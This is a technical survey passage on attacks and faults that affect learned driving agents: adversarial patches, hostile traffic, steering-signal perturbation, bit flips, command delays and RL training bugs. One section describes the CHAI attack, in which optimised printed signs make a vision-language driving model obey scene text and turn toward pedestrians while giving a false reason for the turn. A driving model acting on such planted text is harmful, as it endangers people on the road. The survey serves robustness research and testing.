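TCP's GPS rule kept the car in its lane by overriding the waypoints that the patch had altered. Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's predicted direction with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane with TCP's rules on. When they switched the rules off, the patch caused a lane infraction. They calculate that the GPS rules alone make a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the town.

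A steering patch therefore has to bend the waypoints enough to take the car out of its lane but not enough to trigger the rule. This limit doesn't apply to a stopping patch, because the rule replaces the steering angle but not the speed.

NEAT was harder to steer off course. At the right turn, the patch made the network predict a weaker turn, but the car followed its normal path even with the rules off. Wong and colleagues think the PID controller was probably responsible, but the same controller did pass on a constant false direction when they inserted one by hand. The patch's effect may have been too small or too brief to change the car's path, and the controller may not be able to reject false predictions in general.

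The evidence is thin in places because it comes from one town, with one location for stopping and two for steering. The steering results cover only the other two agents, although Rails would have been an informative target because it uses no GPS targets and outputs its commands directly. The rules should also protect an RL-trained network, because they act on the waypoints after the network produces them. An RL agent that outputs steering directly and has no such rules would not have this protection.

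### Steering an RL-trained agent to a chosen place

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an agent trained with an actor-critic RL algorithm to drive in CarRacing, a simple racing game viewed from above. The attacker knew the policy's weights and placed a fixed grey pattern of 25 × 30 pixels on or beside the track.

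Their attacker specifies where the car should end up instead of how it should steer. The loss is the difference between the scene and an image of the desired final state, summed over 25 time steps:

Σₜ ‖oₜ − o_target‖²

To compute the gradient, the attacker has to predict how the pattern changes the action, how the action moves the car, and what the car will observe next. Buddareddygari and colleagues trained a second network to predict the next image from the current image and the action. They collected training data for this network by adding noise to the policy's actions, so the data also covered places an undisturbed car would never reach.

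Wong and colleagues' method has no such prediction. Their recorded images come from undisturbed drives, so once a patch starts to turn the car, the camera captures the patch from angles the recordings may not include. This matters little for a stopping attack, in which the car stays on its normal path, but it could weaken a steering attack.

The optimised patterns misled the agent in all three scenarios, in which it would normally have gone straight, left or right. Random patterns had little effect. The car reached the target location but did not quite match the target orientation. A fixed object can therefore steer an RL-trained policy, but the test conditions favoured the attack. Each grey value could change by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and during optimisation every attempt started from the same position on the same track. The attack was weaker when the object was moved partly out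 of view.

### Signs for language-model drivers

Some newer agents use a large vision-language model to choose a manoeuvre, and such a model can read text in its camera image. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with signs that people can also read. One target was DriveLM, an agent that answers a chain of questions about the scene before deciding what to do. In the demonstration, it ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rather than on a policy trained to drive by RL.

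A sign's wording alone may not be enough to mislead a driving model. With pedestrians crossing, DriveLM correctly stopped in front of a sign reading "Proceed", but it drove on when Burbano and colleagues changed the sign's colours. Their method first uses another language model to help build a dictionary of promising phrases, then searches for the combination of text, colour, font, size and position that most often produces the answer the attacker wants. It optimises over several images because the attacker knows the place but not the exact image the car will take.

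The attacker must query the model beforehand and know its task and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but doesn't need the model's weights. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8 per cent of cases on DriveLM, and in at least 87 per cent in the best tests of printed signs against a small robotic vehicle. Success means the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, so the DriveLM figure is not a collision rate.

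The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes a model that turned left towards crossing pedestrians because of a sign, while its output attributed the turn to traffic signals or lane markings. According to Burbano and colleagues, the model can still recognise the pedestrians in such cases. If so, a better object detector would not help, because the error is treating text in the scene as an instruction. An agent without a language model can't make this error. The RL-trained agent CLEAR contains a language model but does not answer in words, and these experiments do not cover agents of that type.

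### Traffic that provokes a crash

Another vehicle can cause a crash without misleading any sensor. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained vehicles to do this in a simple motorway simulator. They first used PPO to train a driving agent among cars that followed fixed rules. The agent observed the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and could change lane to either side, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

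Srinivasan and colleagues then kept this agent fixed and used TD3 to train a surrounding vehicle as an adversary. The adversary earned a reward of 1 if only the driving agent crashed, 0.5 if both vehicles crashed, −1 if only the adversary crashed, and 0 otherwise. The driving agent earned less reward among vehicles trained this way than among the rule-based ones. A new agent trained in the hostile traffic earned more reward and drove for longer in 100 test runs.

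They give no collision rate, and a lower reward can also mean that the agent drove more slowly. The adversary also receives a reward of 0.5 for a crash that involves both vehicles, so it can gain reward by ramming the agent. An unavoidable crash gives no information about the agent's policy, so a tester would have to check whether the agent could have prevented each crash by braking or changing lane in time. The same method would work against an imitation-trained agent, because the adversary learns only from the outcome of each drive.

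### Altering the steering command

An attack can also change the agent's actions after the agent has computed them. Research on attacks against RL policies began with attacks on observations. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to attack the actions, which correspond to the actuators in a machine.

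*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early application of these attacks to driving, compared two agents on a CARLA motorway. The car travelled at 16 m/s and had to overtake six vehicles moving at 6 m/s. One agent was an end-to-end policy, trained with SAC, whose input was images in which the simulator had labelled every pixel by object type. The other was CARLA's built-in autopilot, a modular agent that plans a path from map data and follows it with PID controllers. Neither agent crashed when there was no attack.

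Both agents output an adjustment Δₜ to the steering, which the vehicle blends with its previous command. The attacker adds a perturbation δₜ, no larger than ε, to this adjustment:

steeringₜ = (1 − ρ)(Δₜ + δₜ) + ρ · steeringₜ₋₁

*Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, gives ρ as 0.9. With ε = 1, the attacker can then shift the steering by up to 0.1 in one step of a tenth of a second. If the agent did not react, ten such steps would add up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, about two thirds of the way to full lock. But the agent keeps control of the throttle and brake, and it can steer the other way as soon as it observes the deviation.

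The attacker is itself a policy trained with SAC. Its reward at each step is

R = C + I · r + (1 − I) · m

C is positive for a side collision, negative for any other collision and zero if there is none. The switch I equals 1 only at critical moments, when the angle between the direction from the car to the nearest other vehicle and that vehicle's line of travel is at least 30 degrees. This happens while the two are passing. At those moments r rewards driving towards the other vehicle. At all other times m penalises any perturbation, so the attacker learns to wait for a critical moment.

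The attacker uses sensors separate from the agent's own. It either watches the road through an extra camera on the roof or infers what the car is doing from an inertial measurement unit, which records acceleration and rotation. The inertial data alone were not good enough for ordinary training, so Wu and colleagues trained the inertial attacker partly by having it copy the camera-based one.

With ε = 1, the camera-based attack reduced the RL agent's driving reward by about 84 per cent, and nearly all the side collisions happened at the first vehicle the agent tried to pass. The inertial version was somewhat less effective. Both attacks weakened sharply as ε fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

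To compare the two agents, Wu and colleagues ran the camera-based attack at 13 values of ε from 0 to 1.2, with ten drives at each value. Successful attacks became the most common outcome once the average perturbation reached about 0.5 for the RL agent and 0.6 for the modular one. The attack made the RL agent collide in 0.87 seconds on average and 0.3 seconds at its fastest, compared with 1.14 and 0.9 seconds for the modular agent. Wu and colleagues note that both averages are below 1.25 seconds, their figure for a human driver's best reaction time in complex traffic, so a person at the wheel could hardly have intervened.

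The researchers attribute the modular agent's advantage to its PID controller, which immediately corrects any deviation from the planned path, whereas the RL agent may sacrifice accuracy for speed because it is rewarded for both. This explanation is plausible, but one agent also plans from a map while the other works from images, and the study includes only one agent of each design.

The 2025 follow-up also changes the ranking. Wu and colleagues found the modular agent robust against small perturbations but highly susceptible to large ones. The end-to-end RL agent coped better with large perturbations but otherwise followed the path less accurately. A third agent, also trained by RL but on eight numbers such as speed and path deviation instead of images, stayed stable up to a threshold and then deteriorated sharply. The 2023 result therefore holds for weak attacks but is not a general finding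 about RL.

In 2023, the group tried two defences for the RL agent. *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2023), a short companion paper, also describes them. The first defence continued the agent's training while the attack was running. The agent then followed its path better under attack but worse without one, because it had partly forgotten its normal driving. The second used a progressive neural network, which keeps the original network for normal driving and adds another for driving under attack. This worked better than the first defence under attack and preserved normal driving, but the agent has to know when an attack is under way to switch networks.

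The 2025 design adds that missing part, a detector that compares the car's movement with a model of how it should move. When the detector raises an alarm, the system adds an RL-trained correction to the ordinary feedback controller. Wu and colleagues report that this reduced the car's deviation from its path during attacks by up to 78 per cent.

### How much access each attack needs

Buddareddygari and colleagues call attacks on observations impractical because the attacker needs direct access to the car's perception software. For example, the timed attack by Fan and colleagues needs this access throughout the drive. Attacks through objects in the scene or through the control signals have different requirements.

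| Route | Access to the car | Needed beforehand | During the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered observation | Data path between sensor and network | Weights, or a substitute network, for gradient methods | Read and rewrite data within each time step |
| Printed patch | None | Weights, and images of the location | Nothing |
| Text sign | None | Queries to the model; its task and system prompt | Show the sign |
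| Hostile vehicle | None | A copy of the agent to train against | Drive close to the car, at some risk |
| Altered steering | The steering signal, and a place for an extra sensor | A copy of the agent to train against | Perturb the signal for about a second |

Patches and signs need the least access, but the attacker has to get the car to pass a particular place. A hostile vehicle can follow its target and adapt, though in reality someone would have to be in it or control it remotely.

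The steering attack is not much easier to carry out than an attack on camera data. Wu and colleagues suggest sending falsified messages on the vehicle's internal network or causing electromagnetic interference in the steering cable, and they expect the attacker to install the equipment with the help of a dishonest garage. They call the attack black-box because it doesn't use the agent's weights or sensor readings. But the attacker trains the attack against an identical copy of the agent, which may be hard to get for a commercial car.

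An attacker with access to the car's internal systems may also avoid some of the protection that defeated the steering patches. Wong and colleagues assumed that their attacker could not change the GPS readings, so the agent had a correct position to compare with its waypoints. Someone who can rewrite camera images on the car's computer might also be able to rewrite the position, and perturbing the steering signal bypasses the GPS rule.

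## Corrupting neurons and weights inside the trained network

An agent can also fail when its input images are correct and its steering signal is intact, if the numbers inside its network change. A high-energy particle or insufficient supply voltage can flip a bit in memory, and faulty software can overwrite a value. Testers simulate these faults by writing wrong numbers into the network while the agent drives.

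### An injection with PyTorchFI

In a convolutional network, a neuron is a single number in a layer's output, which the layer computes by applying one filter at one position. The weights are the numbers in the filters. Piazzesi and colleagues corrupted both in the imitation-trained waypoint agent from *Learning by cheating*. Their tool was PyTorchFI, an add-on to PyTorch, the Python library on which that agent runs. Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced it in *PyTorchFI*. Injecting a wrong neuron value takes five steps:

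1. Choose the fault model. The tool offers a random value, a zero or a single flipped bit, and testers can write their own.
2. Load the agent's network. PyTorchFI passes one dummy image through it and records the number of layers and their sizes, so that it can check whether a chosen location exists.
3. Choose the location, which for a neuron means a layer, a channel, a row and a column.
4. Attach a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a layer has computed its output. The hook overwrites the chosen number, and the next layer continues with the wrong value.
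5. Run the agent in the simulator and log what the car does.

The size check matters because the layers' outputs get smaller through the network. The waypoint agent's main network, a ResNet-34, reduces a 384 × 160-pixel image to 192 × 80 positions in its first layer and to 12 × 5 in its last.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that injection slowed image classifiers by less than 10 milliseconds per run, whereas simulating the hardware in detail can be 10,000 to a million times slower. PyTorchFI is less realistic than such a simulation, however, because it can't reproduce a fault in a processor register directly, so the tester has to translate the fault into wrong neurons or weights. The tool as they describe it also covers only convolutions, so an agent that contains a language model, such as CLEAR, would need hooks on other types of layer.

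### Neurons, weights and the duration of a fault

Weight injection needs no hook because the tester changes the stored number before the drive, and the error persists. A wrong weight also affects more of the network at once. The first layer of the waypoint agent applies each filter at 192 × 80 positions, so one wrong weight can alter 15,360 neurons, though all in the same channel.

PyTorchFI's ready-made functions can corrupt one random neuron in the whole network or one in each convolutional layer. In a ResNet-34, the per-layer version introduces more than 30 errors at once. Some occur close to the output, with few layers left that could mask them, so this is a much harsher test than a single error.

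By default, the new value is a random number between −1 and 1. This may be smaller than the neuron's usual value, which would make the injection very mild. Piazzesi and colleagues widened the range, in some runs to ±10,000.

A hook that stays attached corrupts the same neuron in every image, as a defective memory cell would. To imitate a transient fault, the tester removes the hook after one image, so for a policy that acts 20 times a second, the fault lasts only a twentieth of a second. If the code instead picks a new random location at every step, the disturbance continues but keeps moving, which doesn't correspond to any single hardware fault. A report on an injection therefore has to state how long it lasted and whether the location stayed the same.

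### Flipping one bit of the weight 0.5

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number E, and 23 fraction bits that encode a fraction f between 0 and 1. Its value is

(−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 127)

For the weight 0.5, s and f are 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on the bit:

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
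|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. If the weight was between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result), and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. Only one of a weight's 32 bits has this effect, so about 3 per cent of random flips produce a huge value.

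Many networks now use shorter number formats to save memory and energy. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps all eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one can still turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, and a random flip is twice as likely to hit that bit as in a 32-bit number. *V-ABFT* (2026), a proposal for detecting such errors, rates exponent flips in this format as catastrophic, sign flips as moderate and fraction flips as minor. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has five exponent bits, and the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

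Quantisation to eight-bit integers (INT8) limits the damage much more. It stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale factor that a group of weights shares. If the largest weight in the group is 1.27, the scale is 0.01 and 0.5 becomes the integer 50, or 00110010. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.78, a change of 1.28, which is the largest any single flip can cause. Flipping the next bit gives 1.14, and flipping the lowest gives 0.51.

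Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared bit flips in bfloat16 and INT8 weights on a robot-arm policy trained by imitation. In bfloat16, ten or more random flips produced NaN. In INT8, 300 random flips changed the arm's commands by only about 0.004, compared with a typical command size of 0.8. However, the INT8 test left the scale factors intact. These are usually floating-point numbers, and a flip in one of them would alter its whole group of weights.

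### The path of an error through the layers

If the neuron that should hold 0.9 but holds 900 feeds a convolution with 3 × 3 filters and 64 output channels, the error spreads to nine neurons in each channel, or 576 in all. A weight of 0.01 raises a receiving neuron's value by about 9, and a weight of −0.01 lowers it by the same amount.

Most convolutional networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If an error of −9 drops a neuron from 0.4 to −8.6, ReLU turns the result into 0. If the neuron should have been negative, the error disappears. But ReLU has no upper limit, so an error of +9 passes through.

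Max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. With the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, an error that changes the 0.9 to 0 has no effect, because the result is still 1.3, but an error that changes it to 900 makes the result 900. Average pooling over the same four values would pass on every error at a quarter of its size.

Normalisation can confine an error or spread it. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-34 uses, relies on averages that stay fixed after training, so an error in one neuron doesn't change how the others are normalised. Language models normalise using averages calculated from the current values, which include the error. Suppose a layer holds 100 values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one of them becomes 900. The mean rises to 9 and the standard deviation to about 90, so after normalisation the other 99 values all lie close to −0.1, and the differences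 between them, which carried the information, almost vanish.

A ResNet also has skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. An error can bypass layers that might have masked it through these connections.

The last step differs between agents. In the waypoint agent, an extreme value in one heatmap cell pulls the waypoint to that cell, but the waypoint can't leave the heatmap unless the error is infinity or NaN. In a network that computes the steering angle as a plain weighted sum, only the range of the steering command limits a huge error.

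Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, point out that most of these operations are monotone, so a larger error at the start usually leads to a larger error at the end. Harmful flips therefore cluster in the high-order bits. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives formulas for the expected squared error after random bit flips. The error depends on the number format, the number of inputs per neuron, the share of zero weights, whether the activation function has an upper limit, and the depth of the network. Together, these factors determine whether errors shrink, add up or grow from layer to layer.

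### Class labels and steering angles

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so an error changes the answer only if it changes which score is highest. Mahmoud and colleagues ran more than 107 million injections on six INT8 image classifiers, each flipping one bit of one random neuron. Slightly less than 1 per cent of the flips changed the top class.

Every error that reaches a steering output changes the angle, usually by too little to matter, so the tester has to decide how large a deviation counts as a failure. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) argues that this limit would be hard to set in advance even if the best angle were known.

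Chen, Li and Pattabiraman flipped single bits during the calculations of classifiers and two driving networks, all trained on fixed datasets rather than by RL. The flips caused wrong outputs in 14.9 per cent of cases for the classifiers and 23.8 per cent for the driving networks. In one case, the steering angle changed from 156.58° to −46.47°.

This is weak evidence that steering outputs are more fragile. The two figures for classifiers, under 1 per cent and 14.9 per cent, are much further apart than the figures for classifiers and driving networks in the second study. The number format, where the fault is injected and which network is used may therefore matter more than the type of output. A wrong steering angle for a single image may also do no harm, because the car turns only slightly before the next image arrives.

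### Faults in navigation policies trained by RL

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), Wan, Anwar and colleagues injected hardware faults during and after training in two simulated tasks. They describe it as the first comprehensive study of hardware faults in RL.

In the simpler task, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without entering a trap. It learns by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and picks the highest. One version stores these values in a table and the other computes them with a neural network, and both use eight-bit numbers. In the other task, a drone flies through a building and has to avoid obstacles for as long as possible. Its network takes the front camera's image and chooses among 25 actions. Wan and colleagues repeated each grid experiment 1,000 times and each test of the trained drone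 100 times.

The bit error rate, the share of all bits that are wrong, measures the amount of corruption. During training on the grid, bit flips in a single episode did little harm if they were few or came early, because the agent had time to learn again. A few runs with flips ended with a better policy than undisturbed ones, possibly because the noise made the agent explore more. Many flips shortly before the end of training spoiled the result. The table needed about twice as many episodes to recover as the neural network.

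Permanent faults hold a bit at 0 or 1. The neural network learned normally with up to 0.7 per cent of its bits stuck at 0, but having 0.2 per cent stuck at 1 noticeably reduced performance. Its weights are mostly small and contain about seven times as many 0 bits as 1 bits, so a bit stuck at 0 often changes nothing, whereas a bit stuck at 1 can create a large weight. The drone showed the same pattern when 0.1 per cent of the bits were stuck.

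In the trained grid agent, an error that lasted one step had a negligible effect, because later actions could make up for one wrong move. The same kind of error did much more harm when it stayed in memory for the whole run.

In the drone experiments, bit flips in the input image did the least harm, because they affected one frame and neighbouring pixels hold similar information. Transient flips in neurons did more harm, and flips in weights did still more, because a convolution reuses each weight across the whole image. Permanent faults in the neurons made the task impossible.

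The first two convolutional layers tolerated bit flips best. ReLU and max pooling follow both layers and can discard wrong values, while the third convolutional layer has no pooling after it. The last layer, which directly determines the drone's action, was the most sensitive.

Wan and colleagues also tested three 16-bit fixed-point formats, which differ in how many bits they reserve for whole numbers. Flipping the highest of these bits turns 0.5 into 8.5 in the format with four, 64.5 in the format with seven, and 512.5 in the format with ten. The format with four whole-number bits was consistently the most robust, and its range still covered the network's weights.

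The error rates in this study are very high for ordinary hardware. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, or about 670 million bits in 32-bit format, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 670,000 wrong bits. Such rates are consistent with a chip that has serious defects or too little voltage, not one struck by a single particle. Both tasks also use a fixed list of actions, so the results don't show how an RL policy with a continuous steering output would respond.

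### Later work on RL and robot policies

*FRL-FI* (2022) extended this research to federated RL, in which several agents train a shared policy through a server. Faults can also occur in the server or in its connections to the agents. For comparison, the paper notes that conventional computers typically need a bit error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, tested an agent that plays Minecraft. Its planner, a large language model, plans the subtasks, and its controller, a smaller network they describe as RL-based, chooses each action. They ran both in INT8 and flipped random bits in the results of the matrix multiplications, with at least 100 runs per setting. The planner's success rate collapsed at a bit error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the controller tolerated rates up to about 10⁻⁴, 5,000 times higher.

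They give several reasons why faults in the planner do more harm than faults in the controller. The planner runs only occasionally, so one bad plan can misdirect hundreds of steps, whereas the controller chooses again at every step and often has more than one acceptable action. The planner also contains a few neurons with unusually large values, and normalisation spread the errors. In one example, a single fault raised the mean used for normalisation from 5.36 to 9.93. The corresponding figures in the controller barely changed.

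Like the controller, a driving policy acts at every step, so it should also benefit from frequent correction. But an agent with a language model inside its policy may also share the planner's sensitivity to normalisation. The controller's tolerance of errors also varied with the situation. Errors while it searched for a tree mostly led to small detours, but errors while chopping could ruin the task. A car in a junction can similarly tolerate few wrong actions.

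These experiments all changed numbers in software, whereas *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the supply voltage and clock of a microcontroller running Q-learning agents, including one with a small neural network. Faults in the trained network changed the selected action but left the stored weights intact, while faults during training could corrupt the weights. The device signalled when the targeted function was running, which made the faults much easier to time than they would be on an unmodified device.

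### Selected bits in robot and driving networks

Random bit flips are a poor guide to the worst case. On the robot arms, Gao and colleagues used the gradient to find the INT8 weight bits that would change the arm's command most. In one test, the policy completed 88 per cent of its tasks without flips and 80 per cent with 300 random flips, but it failed all 50 attempts with three flips selected this way.

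The layer that produces the action mattered more than whether the output was continuous. Policies that calculate the command directly and policies that choose each value from 256 classes both failed after very few selected flips, so a discrete output gave no protection. Flow-matching policies, which refine random noise into a command over several steps, failed only after roughly 100 to 300 flips.

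In the policy with direct output, the most damaging bits were mainly in the language model's first layer and in the output layer. Wan and colleagues had found that early layers tolerated errors best, but they flipped random bits in a convolutional network with pooling, and a language model has no pooling to discard the errors. A tester can't assume that the layers most sensitive in one network will also be the most sensitive in another.

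The closest evidence for cars comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They flipped pairs of weight bits in the network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tested it in the CARLA simulator. They chose pairs because common error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. Their framework, STAFI, searches for harmful bits and times the flips. The search selected mostly exponent and sign bits and rarely fraction bits. They attribute part of the network's sensitivity to its last layers, which compute distances and speeds as plain weighted sums and so cannot mask an error.

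Random pairs caused no accidents, and the car got into dangerous situations about as often as in the golden runs. Because those pairs included only sign bits, the comparison doesn't show how often a random exponent flip would cause a crash. Exponent flips can do by far the most damage in a 32-bit network.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on a newer OpenPilot version with a different network design and Float16 weights. Selected bit flips still led to forward collisions in 27.5 per cent of drives, so the shorter format did not remove the danger. Zhao and colleagues do not state how either network was trained, so the collision rates may not hold for an RL-trained policy.

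## Faults in the surrounding code, in timing and during learning

A driving agent can fail even when its neurons and weights are unchanged since training. The code that prepares the image or converts the waypoints may contain a mistake, a command may arrive late, or a bug in the training program may have produced a bad policy. Piazzesi and colleagues define software faults as only those that change neurons or weights while the network runs, which excludes all of these cases. They justify this definition by citing known bugs in neural-network software and faults in graphics processors.

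### Where the mistake can be

No one codes a learned behaviour by hand, so a tester has to look for mistakes in the program that drives the car, the library that runs the network, or the program that trained the network.

The waypoint agent of Chen and colleagues shows how a mistake in the driving program can spread through the formula that converts waypoints to positions on the road. On flat ground, the distance to a point that appears v pixel rows below the horizon is

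distance = f · h / v

where f is the focal length in pixels and h is the height of the camera. Suppose a developer enters 1.54 metres for a camera mounted at 1.40 metres. Every waypoint then moves 10 per cent farther away, both forwards and sideways. The agent calculates its target speed from the spacing of the waypoints, so it tries to drive 10 per cent too fast. The arc it steers along has a radius 10 per cent too large, so it also turns too gently, although the network's output is correct.

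If the training program had used the same wrong height, the network would have learned to predict image positions that the faulty conversion maps to the correct locations. An RL-trained policy could also learn to compensate for a bug present throughout training. The danger comes from a difference between the code used in training and the code in the car.

*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) identifies 18 causes and 13 affected components among 885 bugs from 80 robot software projects.

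A defect in the machine-learning library comes closest to Piazzesi and colleagues' definition, because it can produce wrong neuron values directly. But a faulty convolution routine would usually produce errors in a regular pattern, for instance along one edge of every image or for every layer of a certain size, so corrupting a single random neuron imitates it poorly.

A tester cannot find a bug in the training program by looking for corrupted weights, because the weights are exactly what the faulty program computed.

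### AVFI and late commands

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *AVFI*, presented a tool that injects faults into the whole chain from sensor to steering in CARLA. It offers four classes of fault:

- Data faults change camera images, lidar or GPS readings, or measurements such as the car's speed.
- Hardware faults flip bits, or hold them at one value, in processors, sensors and communication links. They can also corrupt a command on its way from the network to the car.
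- Timing faults delay data, lose it or deliver it in the wrong order.
- Machine-learning faults add noise to the network's weights.

Jha and colleagues used noise in the weights to represent hardware failures, whereas Piazzesi and colleagues call the same kind of change a software fault. The injected error can be identical, so the label depends on which cause the tester intends to simulate.

Jha and colleagues tested timing faults on an agent that drives from a front camera, using a convolutional network trained by imitation. They delayed the network's output to the car by a set number of frames. The simulator ran at 15 frames per second, so a 30-frame delay lasted 2 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 20 metres. Traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly as the delay grew. Jha and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and they tested only one agent.

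A simple model of lane keeping shows why delay is so harmful. Let y be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose the agent corrects it in proportion to what it observed τ seconds ago:

dy/dt = −k · y(t − τ)

Without a delay, the error dies away smoothly. Once kτ exceeds about 0.37, the car overshoots the centre and swings back. Above π/2 (about 1.57), each swing is larger than the last. With k = 1 per second, a delay of half a second causes swings that settle, while a delay of 2 seconds makes the car weave wider and wider until it leaves the lane. A real car also needs time to change direction, so it tolerates less delay than this.

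*SWIFT* (2026) reports the effect of delayed commands on a more recent agent in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark. The driving score fell to 50.24 out of 100 with a delay of 500 milliseconds and to 11.32 with a delay of 1,000 milliseconds. At the longer delay, the agent succeeded in six of 660 drives (0.91 per cent). The paper concludes that the delay must be kept to about 100 milliseconds, but the experiment tested no value between 100 and 500.

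The delay in this experiment also made the agent decide less often, because it made each new decision only after the previous command had taken effect. At a delay of 1,000 milliseconds, it decided once per second. The results therefore reflect both later and less frequent commands. A tester can separate the two effects by keeping the decision rate fixed, as one setting in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does. There, the Rails agent, which learned from rewards calculated on recorded drives, decides every 50 milliseconds with or without an added delay of 50 milliseconds.

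Real delays also vary from moment to moment. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a small neural-network car and a simulated copy of it. In the simulation, the researchers delayed the camera image by up to 300 milliseconds. They caution that a constant delay differs from one that comes in bursts, and that they did not delay the commands, although the command link had the worst occasional delays. On the real car, the camera failed to deliver eight frames on time over three sessions. The software held the last safe command each time and nothing went wrong. But this car drives at 0.15 m/s, so it covers only 4.5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, compared with 3 metres at 10 m/s.

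The closest evidence for RL-trained agents is Xiong and Chang's delay attack, which made their PPO agent crash more often only when an adversary chose when the delays occurred. A test with random delays can therefore miss a serious weakness. RL may help if the simulator includes a delay during training, because the policy is then rewarded for how it drives with late commands and can learn to act earlier.

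### Real bugs in reinforcement-learning programs

*muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) sorts the mistakes developers make into 48 types of fault, based on 2,787 items from GitHub and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. At least two people labelled each item. An earlier taxonomy, in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021), has 11 types and concentrates on mistakes in writing an RL algorithm from scratch, whereas *muPRL* focuses on mistakes in configuring an existing, reliable implementation.

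Many of the faults concern the reward. A reward may fail to cover everything the agent can do, or arrive so rarely that the agent hardly learns from it. A faulty reward also led one of Jaeger and colleagues' policies to wait at green lights.

A discount factor (γ) that is too low makes an agent short-sighted. At 20 decisions per second, an event five seconds ahead is 100 steps away. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of its full weight, but with γ = 0.9 it counts for only about 0.00003. An agent trained with the lower value has practically no reason to brake early to avoid a collision five seconds away.

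Faults in the termination flag, which marks the end of a drive, can reverse the meaning of a crash. Q-learning moves its estimate for the latest action towards

r, if the drive has ended
r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), if it continues

Suppose a collision has a reward of −1 and a fresh drive is worth 20 points. If the program fails to mark the collision as the end of the drive and the simulator puts the car back at the start, the second line applies. The collision then appears to be worth −1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.8 points instead of −1.

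Other faults include exploring too little or too much, updating the network at the wrong intervals, stopping training too early, and failing to scale the observations. Developers can also introduce a fault after training, for example by making a policy always choose its most likely action although it learned to choose at random.

The simulator may also contain bugs, and an RL agent may find and exploit them before a developer notices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists examples from networking and drone research, such as a simulator that moves each vehicle twice per step or fails to empty its queues between episodes. It recommends first running simple scripted policies, including one that does nothing and one known to be bad, because impossible results from these policies mean the simulator is wrong.

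### Planting a bug and training again

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests finds bugs. A tester makes a small deliberate change to a program, producing a "mutant", and checks whether the tests detect the change. A detected mutant counts as "killed". For a learned agent, the tester changes the training program and so has to train the agent again.

Two runs of the same RL program can produce quite different agents, which makes a single comparison meaningless. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of planted fault from their taxonomy, implemented eight of them, and compared agents statistically:

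1. Train ten agents with the correct program, each from a different random seed.
2. Plant a fault, such as a lower discount factor, and train ten more agents from the same ten seeds. This gives ten pairs that practised on the same sequence of starting situations.
3. Run both agents of each pair on test scenarios and count successes and failures.
4. Apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. A pair counts as killed if this probability is below 5 per cent and the mutant is the worse of the two.
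5. Discard faults that make no detectable difference even in the training scenarios, and faults so severe that the agent fails in more than 90 per cent of the training scenarios the original could handle.

For example, if the original fails in 2 of 50 scenarios and the mutant in 10, the probability is about 3 per cent and the test detects the fault. If the mutant fails in only 7, the probability is about 16 per cent and the test does not detect the fault.

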